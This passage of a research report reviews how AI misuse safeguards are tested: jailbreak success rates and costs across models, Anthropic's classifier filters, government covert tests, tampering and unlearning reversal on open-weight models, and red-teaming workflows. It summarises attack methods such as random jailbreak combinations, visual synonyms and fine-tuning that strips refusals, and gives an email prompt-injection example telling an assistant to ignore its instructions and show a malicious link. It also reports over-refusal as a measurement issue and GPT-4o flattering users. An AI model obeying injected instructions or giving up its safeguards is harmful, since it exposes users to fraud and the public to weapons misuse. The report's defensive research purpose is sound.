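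Specialists can also draw on experience in other industries. Many respondents compared incident reporting with aviation, where airlines and regulators learn from accidents and near misses. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because a provider can miss chatbot misuse far more easily than an airline can miss a plane crash.

The written comments are in some ways more useful than the percentages. Respondents warned that audits lack standard methods and depend on independent, competent auditors. They also pointed out that a company assessing its own model has a financial interest in approving it, and one cautioned that too many incident reports could make the important ones easy to miss. Before paying for an audit, a developer can use these comments to raise questions such as who chooses the auditor and whether anyone has the power to delay the launch.

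Researchers could make such surveys more informative by asking experts how much a measure would reduce risk as companies actually carry it out, and for a range showing their uncertainty. They could also ask experts to predict results that will soon be known, such as how often a planned attack will defeat a new filter, and then give more weight to those who predict well. A developer can test a particular filter by attacking it and counting how often it fails, without needing a panel's opinion.

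## Attack tests of refusal training and filters

In an attack test, people or programs try to get forbidden answers out of a model and record how often they succeed, or how much time or money it takes. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best-defended models had become much harder to break, but other leading models still failed against attacks that anyone could assemble from public sources.

### Where each safeguard acts

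Refusal training changes the model itself, but the training examples cover only some of the ways to word a harmful request. The model may still answer a request worded unlike any of the examples. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains the model to reason about the safety rules before it answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend this method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They also advise training models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't just tell the model to drop its rules.

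Filters leave the model unchanged, and disguised or indirect wording often gets past filters that check only text. Timm and colleagues therefore suggest adding monitors that examine the model's intermediate reasoning or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Running a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, takes little extra computation because the model has already done most of what is needed.

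Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across a user's conversations, and the provider can then restrict or close the account. It can catch someone who spreads a forbidden request over many innocent-looking questions, but often only after the user has the answer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

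Providers can also apply different safeguards to different accounts. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that the paid US accounts in the test had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Results from one kind of account may therefore not hold for another.

### What testers count

To calculate an attack success rate, testers need a rule for what counts as a success. Timm and colleagues, published through the non-profit FAR.AI, used three automated graders. The first checked whether the model had complied, the second whether the answer was relevant, and the third how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

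In a check against 600 responses that people had labelled, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, so the published counts are probably too low. In biology, the graders missed 33% of the harmful responses. The labellers were experts in red teaming rather than in chemistry or biology, and nobody checked whether the instructions in the responses would work.

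Other tests measure how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Hours are easier to relate to a real attacker than a success rate, but they depend on the testers' skill and luck. FAR.AI instead estimates how much money an attacker with its tools would spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak.

None of these measures counts false refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to correct for this with a safety index launched in December 2026. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It uses four public test sets and a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common attacks. It covers only harms that almost everyone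 condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out many of the borderline questions that a cautious model is most likely to refuse unnecessarily.

### What a filter costs in refusals and computing power

Anthropic has published detailed figures on its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Its staff write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses the list to generate example requests and answers in many styles and languages. Anthropic trains an input filter and an output filter on these examples. The output filter scores an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a dangerous one partway through.

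When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against one of its models, adding filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. When Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The second test differed from the first in its attackers as well as in using a less strict version.

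The original output filter checked answers without the requests that prompted them, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks both together. To save computing power, a lightweight probe screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1%. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

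Even with a false refusal rate of 0.05%, a filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 in every million requests are dangerous and the filter catches nine of them. It would also block about 500 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be dangerous. With a false refusal rate of 0.38%, it would block about 3,800 harmless requests. A provider that closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish innocent users, which is one reason to look for repeated attempts instead.

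### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading developers' safeguards since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two tests, six months apart, in which an expert tried to get a model to answer requests for help with biological misuse. The first took ten minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second, against a different system, took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

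The comparison covers only two systems, so it does not show how fast safeguards in general are improving. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, including the stronger of these two. The jailbreaks produced forbidden information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems in AISI's latest tests. Models that resisted requests about biology were often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, partly because developers had built some filters only for biological misuse. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses are easier to defend because a strict filter on them blocks fewer useful requests.

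FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard shows similar differences between companies. Timm and colleagues started from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. They ran all 1,500 against four models, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

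Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the tests were run in stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests about one type of threat, then on at least half of 24 others. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75% of 72 requests about that threat. The cost estimates in the table apply to random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
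|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 6% of the random attacks broke Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert red teamer built. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cheapest break cost $24, for Grok 4.5 on cyber threats. The expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 on the other four threats.

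The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They can be used to rank the models by how hard each is to break, but not to estimate what a particular criminal would pay.

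Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. AISI's experts had hours to try one approach after another. An expert with that much time might therefore still have succeeded against the two models that resisted the attacks in July 2026. AISI's published results cover models released up to October 2025, so they do not show whether one would have.

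### Capability, robustness and AI agents

Capability only weakly predicted how well models resisted attack in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests and sells protections for AI systems. AISI compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with how often attacks from the competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

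The competition is also the source of Bengio and colleagues' figure that attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making unauthorised payments. Only about 3% of the attempts worked, but for most of the forbidden actions, nearly every agent failed within 10 to 100 attempts.

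Many of these attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent processes, such as a web page. A prompt injection can make an agent act against its innocent user, whereas a person asking for weapons instructions is trying to misuse the model directly. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well filters block information about biological weapons.

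Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, in late 2026. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports that within 15 prompt injection attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The best result is far below the 50% rate from 2025, even though testers made more attempts. The attacks and tasks may have differed, so the drop does not directly measure progress. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

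### Single prompts and whole conversations

A paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 criticises single-prompt tests. According to Business Standard's summary, a model may refuse at first and then give the same information after several follow-up questions. A request for help with a scam can look harmless when the user spreads it over several messages, because only the whole conversation reveals its purpose. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

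Attack tests that use longer conversations are closer to how people use chatbots, but they also give the model more chances to fail. A fair comparison between models would therefore need conversations of similar length.

Anthropic also objects to refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well, even though a person in distress may need a kind answer and directions to human help. The paper advises testers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also warns that AI graders may favour longer answers, or accept a harmful one because it includes a warning. Separate guidance from Anthropic asks testers to choose how they access a model based on the risk they are studying. This matters for the Artificial Analysis index, which tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models on local machines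 without added filters, so it compares whole systems with bare models.

Anthropic sells one of the models that such tests rank, so it has an interest in how people judge the tests. But others have made similar recommendations. Cisco (2026), which sells security products and ran attack tests on 15 models, advises a manual review when a model's attack success rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between testing regimes. Part of Anthropic's criticism also applies to the FAR.AI leaderboard, because its attacks use at most one follow-up message, with wording fixed in advance.

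GAO's investigators adapted as they went. They randomly assigned two of the four platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but MeriTalk reports that the investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the platforms.

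The tests also show how an attack can succeed even when safeguards fail on only a few prompts. According to FedScoop, one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and the rest to safer alternatives. OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies, or about 1% if it reviewed 325 responses, as IBTimes UK reports. An attacker doesn't need most prompts to succeed, and can combine a few useful answers with information from elsewhere.

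### Who paid for the tests

Anthropic designed the Constitutional Classifiers, organised the attacks on them and published the results. It had good reason to present its own filters favourably, but it did disclose that members of the public had broken them. OpenAI told GAO that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind the three responses it considered faulty. OpenAI ran that check itself, and GAO did not verify the result.

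AISI is publicly funded but works with the companies it tests. CyberScoop reports that one company gave British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with no guardrails, and that Anthropic gave UK and US researchers access to its classifier system. Such access helps testers find faults that outsiders might miss, so outsiders may take longer to break the same safeguards. It also gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The Trends Report does not name the systems in its ten-minute and seven-hour tests, which makes it less useful to anyone choosing a model.

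GAO used public money too, and it tested without the companies' knowledge, so they could not prepare. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, wants Congress to legislate on AI safety. GAO did not say which platform gave which plan. It also withheld its prompts, which was reasonable but means outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

FAR.AI calls itself independent, and its leaderboard announcement names no funder. Gray Swan has clearer commercial ties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use its services, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan also sells a filter, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a funding announcement, Gray Swan (2026) advertises its work for leading developers as a sign of trust.

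Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its published results don't always favour its partners. Nvidia, for example, helped develop 12 of Gray Swan's new benchmarks but made the model that did worst on prompt injection. Still, Gray Swan sells protection, so it gains when tests show that models are vulnerable.

Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, and started with the harms that industry partners considered most serious. Companies therefore had some influence over what the index measures, even if they had none over the scores. Gray Swan is also a partner, so the two indices are not entirely independent sources.

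Findings are more convincing when tests with different backers agree. AISI and FAR.AI both found large differences between companies' safeguards. AISI worked with developers and GAO worked in secret, and both got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Harder breaks and actual harm

Fewer people can find a jailbreak when it takes seven hours of expert work instead of ten minutes with a known trick. However, one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it in minutes until the provider blocks it. The time a provider takes to find and fix a jailbreak therefore matters as much as the time an attacker takes to discover it, but the published tests mostly measure the attacker's time.

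A long attack also gives the provider more chances to notice it, since each failed attempt may trigger a filter or leave a refusal in the logs. This helps only if someone acts before the attacker succeeds. In GAO's tests, the investigators got what they wanted despite the refusals and a suspended account.

Marginal risk also matters. If it costs over $14,000 to break Claude Fable 5 and $58 to break Grok 4.5, a person who needs only what Grok can provide has little reason to attack Claude.

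Counting forbidden answers in an attack test also does not measure how much those answers help the user. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. GAO consulted experts and found the plans "largely viable", but some contained inaccurate maps, and one included a date that did not match a scheduled event. Its investigators had also added information from outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with what people could find without AI. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

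AISI did make such a comparison for one task. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a protocol is only one step towards making a weapon, but the result suggests that a safeguard on this kind of information can keep useful help from a novice.

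AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because developing a model with any given capability keeps getting cheaper. It argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can still create an adaptation buffer. AISI cites estimates that open models trail proprietary ones by four to eight months, so this buffer may last only months.

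## Tampering tests on open-weight models

The attack tests described so far leave the model unchanged. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also alter it, which researchers call tampering. Tampering includes fine-tuning the model, editing or deleting its weights, and merging it with another model. A tampering test measures how much alteration a safeguard can withstand and what the model can do once the safeguard is gone.

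### What a developer loses at download

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over three million a month.

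A developer cannot monitor downloaded copies of a model, ban their users or force anyone to install a patch. Users can also leave out the filters, because these are separate programs. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights before release. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of these too, so a developer can only hope to make tampering harder.

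Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download without bearing the expense of removing the safeguards themselves. Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The largest models are harder to misuse this way because running and retraining them takes expensive hardware.

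### How refusals and unlearning come undone

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, and a small number of harmful training examples can undo the training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI brought the refusal rate of its own gpt-oss close to zero while the model kept its scores on general tests. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident too, so a firm that adapts an open-weight model for customer service may make it less safe without knowing unless it tests the model again.

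Unlearning is meant to go further and remove a body of knowledge from a finished model through further training. In practice it seems mostly to hide the knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, none related to the dangerous subject, has undone leading methods. Those examples could not have taught the model a subject such as virology, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

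Researchers often measure tamper resistance in steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights based on a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues find that dozens of steps consistently undo the effects of the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods. Papers proposing tamper-resistant methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack those methods, the best withstand several hundred steps. Methods that withstand more tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

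Claims and later results differ partly because studies lack a common test. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies vary in the attacks they use, the attacker they assume and how they measure success. It offers a shared set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. A developer who reads that a defence is "tamper-resistant" should therefore ask who attacked it and for how long.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

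O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge from entering the model at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered text, and others on the same amount of text filtered to remove biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

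The first filter flagged documents containing terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed the rest, which made up more than 90% of the total. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last part of training and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

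O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no noticeable loss.

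The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models with defences added after training. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. One attack, which manipulated the filtered models' activations, partly succeeded. It raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on the version without visible options.

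Filtering failed when the prompt contained the information: the filtered models answered well when given the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. An AI agent with web search could fetch such a paper itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds less in such cases because a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model.

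They also concede that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and Casper and colleagues suggest that retraining on this scale may cost only tens of dollars. Good training text may be the larger obstacle. The public data set and its questions cost over $200,000 to create, and material that would really help build a weapon should be harder to collect. However, nobody has established how little of it an attacker would need.

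Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain how to alter a virus, but not to be abusive. It is unclear how well filtering would work against hacking, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge.

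The result needs repeating on larger models. The models tested were text-only, had no training to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and Casper also lead the 2026 review that recommends data filtering, so the review is not independent confirmation. Evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging. OpenAI halved the amount of text from several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut. This may be because a model can still learn a subject from half the text. If so, a developer has to remove nearly everything on a topic to get the benefit.

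### OpenAI's test before publishing gpt-oss

Most developers test an open-weight model in the form they publish, which shows little about what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI instead attacked its own model before deciding whether to release it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach its "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known threat.

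Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. They acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training tools. They first removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology with web browsing and another on 264 hacking puzzles like those used in security competitions.

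The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding browsing. On most of the tests, some existing open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

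The cyber version scored below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, it never succeeded without hints. More training barely helped because the model failed mainly at general skills, such as managing its time and using its tools. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that neither version reached High, and the results contributed to the decision to publish.

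OpenAI probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond rival open models, because it didn't give them the same malicious training. But it may have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because its training data were limited and its tools simple. OpenAI was also judging its own product against its own threshold. Its conclusion can become outdated, because anyone can apply later methods to the same weights.

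Even so, the method gives a developer a reason to withhold a model before any harm occurs. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases from successive releases add up.

### Choosing the attacker to test for

The result of a worst-case test depends on the attacker it assumes. A model that gives no useful help to a novice with a weekend to spare might help a funded laboratory with two years. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this assumption vague, and proposes that they fix six attributes before testing:

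- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as virology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Describing the attacker before testing resembles registering the plan for a medical trial, which stops researchers from choosing a convenient question after seeing the results. A developer that did this couldn't later dismiss a bad result by saying that nobody so capable would bother to attack. OpenAI's description of its attacker covers skill, equipment and budget but not how long the attacker could keep working.

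The proposal began as a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang based it on published research and did not test it on releases, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions. It also does not set a level of acceptable risk. A profile of one attacker can miss the chain that Tse and colleagues describe, in which a skilled team does the tampering and a novice uses the result. To cover that case, a developer would have to combine the team's skills and the novice's aims in one profile.

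### Open and closed models as released

Some attackers can misuse an open-weight model without tampering with it. In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models with 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. An answer counted as a violation if it served attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and two of them produced violations on under 1%.

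People wrote the prompts, but a language model judged the answers, and each test was a single message with no follow-up. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of openness itself, because the open-weight model's developer may have put less work into refusals. AISI found that such effort explains most of the difference in robustness between models. But even if an open-weight model matched the best closed models on this test, its developer could not expect the result to hold for altered copies.

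Scale sells red teaming to AI companies, businesses and governments, so it benefits when buyers worry about misuse. But its analysis of the figures doesn't simply call for more refusals. Oathout and colleagues say that most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders. They argue that if a closed model won't explain how to scan a network for open entry points, defenders lose help and attackers switch to a more permissive model.

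### The safety case for openness

Supporters of open models argue that openness can make AI safer, not only that its other benefits outweigh its risk. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which makes this argument, came out of a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. Its authors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models and have a commercial interest in the argument.

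One benefit of open weights is that outside researchers can check a developer's claims, examine how a model works inside and attack it with the same tools a criminal would have. Several results in this report depended on such access. Angell and colleagues needed weights to estimate rare failures, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could test them. Researchers who study a hosted model see only what the provider allows, and the provider can withdraw their access.

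Open-weight models also allow local control. François and colleagues argue that safety depends as much on the whole system and its setting as on the model. A hospital that runs its own copy can choose filters that suit its patients and languages, and avoid unexpected changes by a provider. Security teams can adapt a model to their own network and keep using it if a provider fails. When many organisations set their own protections, one company's mistake or policy change also affects fewer people.

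Small developers have the most at stake because few could afford to train a capable model, and without open weights they would depend on the prices, rules and goodwill of a few large companies. A ban on open release would therefore also determine who can build AI products and who can study them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

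The disagreement is sharpest over the most capable models. François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a general consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison with computer security is strongest where defenders can fix the flaws they find. A software company can patch a flaw within days, but there is no comparable patch for people's vulnerability to a new virus. Even for software, early polling of experts cited by Zhang suggests that AI may favour attackers in the short term. An argument for publishing a model that finds software flaws therefore does not automatically apply to one that helps with virology.

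Scrutiny also helps only if users install the fixes, and when many products are built on the same open model, a flaw in it affects all of them. François and colleagues acknowledge that most hosted models come with some filters, while developers using an open model have to find, connect and test their own, often with tools that duplicate each other or don't work together.

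## What red teaming finds and what developers do with it

Attack and tampering tests measure how often a known safeguard fails. Red teaming also includes searching for faults that nobody has identified yet, so its results depend heavily on who searches, what they can access and how long they have.

### An external exercise from start to finish

OpenAI has had outsiders attack its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans these exercises. A hypothetical case from Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) helps to show what each step involves. A scammer emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their emails, and hidden text in the message tells the assistant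 to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link.

The developer first writes a threat model, which states who might cause harm, to whom and how. Here the attacker is a scammer who wants the user to click on a link that steals data. The scammer can send emails but can't change the assistant's own instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working back to the attacks that could cause it. They also consider ordinary users who run into a fault by accident. Knowing what the model can do also saves effort, because a small model that can't read base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, doesn't need testing with attacks written in it.

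The threat model then guides the choice of testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading or biased pictures, so it needed people with different experience. The email assistant would need an expert in prompt injection, an expert in scams, and speakers of the languages its customers use.

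Next the developer decides which version the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues set out the trade-offs.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, without safeguards | What the underlying model can do | Harder to use and unlike the final product |
| Before launch, with some safeguards | Whether refusals and similar training work | Still unlike the final product |
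| Before launch, with model and system safeguards | Whether the model and its filters work together | May lack account monitoring and enforcement |
| After launch | How the whole product holds up | Users already have access |

Testers' instructions describe the product, its safeguards, the risks to focus on and how to record results. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for new risks, and specifies topics and attackers when it wants structured results. Vague instructions can produce findings with little relevance to real use, while narrow ones steer testers towards faults the developer already suspected.

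Testers then score what they find. OpenAI usually asks them for the full conversation, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Staff have to decide whether the behaviour breaks a company policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. A single bad answer doesn't show how often the fault occurs. When Microsoft checked an image generator for gender bias, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues use language models to grade simple matters such as hate speech, but use specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons science because they find the models less reliable there.

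*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) offers a list of questions that a developer can use as a template for a red-teaming report. A good report lists the version tested, the team's make-up, the time and money spent, and the person in charge of each fix. Feffer and colleagues also want it to list any serious risks that the team knowingly left untested.

At Microsoft, the red team only finds faults, and the product teams fix them. The team behind the email assistant could screen incoming mail for hidden instructions, train the model to prioritise its user's instructions over text in an email, or stop it from showing links. Removing links would make the assistant less useful, but it is the only fix of the three that doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

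In the retest, testers repeat the original attack many times, try variations on it, and check that the assistant still summarises ordinary mail. Even if 30 repeats all fail, the attack could still succeed up to about 10% of the time, by the 3/n rule. Because repairs can introduce new faults, Microsoft put its small Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. OpenAI also turns testers' prompts into automated tests that it can run cheaply on later versions.

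### Faults that testers have found

Some of the faults in these accounts would have been hard to anticipate. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI built protections against this and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice. In an early version of DALL-E, testers got around the block on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the block before launch.

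Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps concerning misleading pictures, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used them to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or safely reworded each one.

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks. One model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests when testers typed them, but often complied when they wrote the same requests across an image. The team also found a serious fault unrelated to any model, which testers would have missed if they had only typed prompts into a chatbot. A video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program,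 and an attacker could reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. Updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network fixed the problem.

Government testers working with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. They had unusually deep access, so outside testers given only a firm's public product will probably find fewer.

OpenAI and Microsoft chose which red-teaming findings to publish, and a company is more likely to describe a fault it has fixed than one it has not. Their accounts show that red teaming can lead to fixes, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

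### From findings to launch decisions

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises that had public reports. These covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led a developer to withhold a model. The developers proposed or made repairs, but often gave so little detail that outsiders couldn't judge whether the repairs had worked.

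Launching anyway can be reasonable, because a fault that a developer can fix in a week is a weak reason to cancel a product. The sample also leans towards launches. Feffer and colleagues found their cases through reports and news stories, and a company that quietly dropped a model after a bad test would probably not have published a report.

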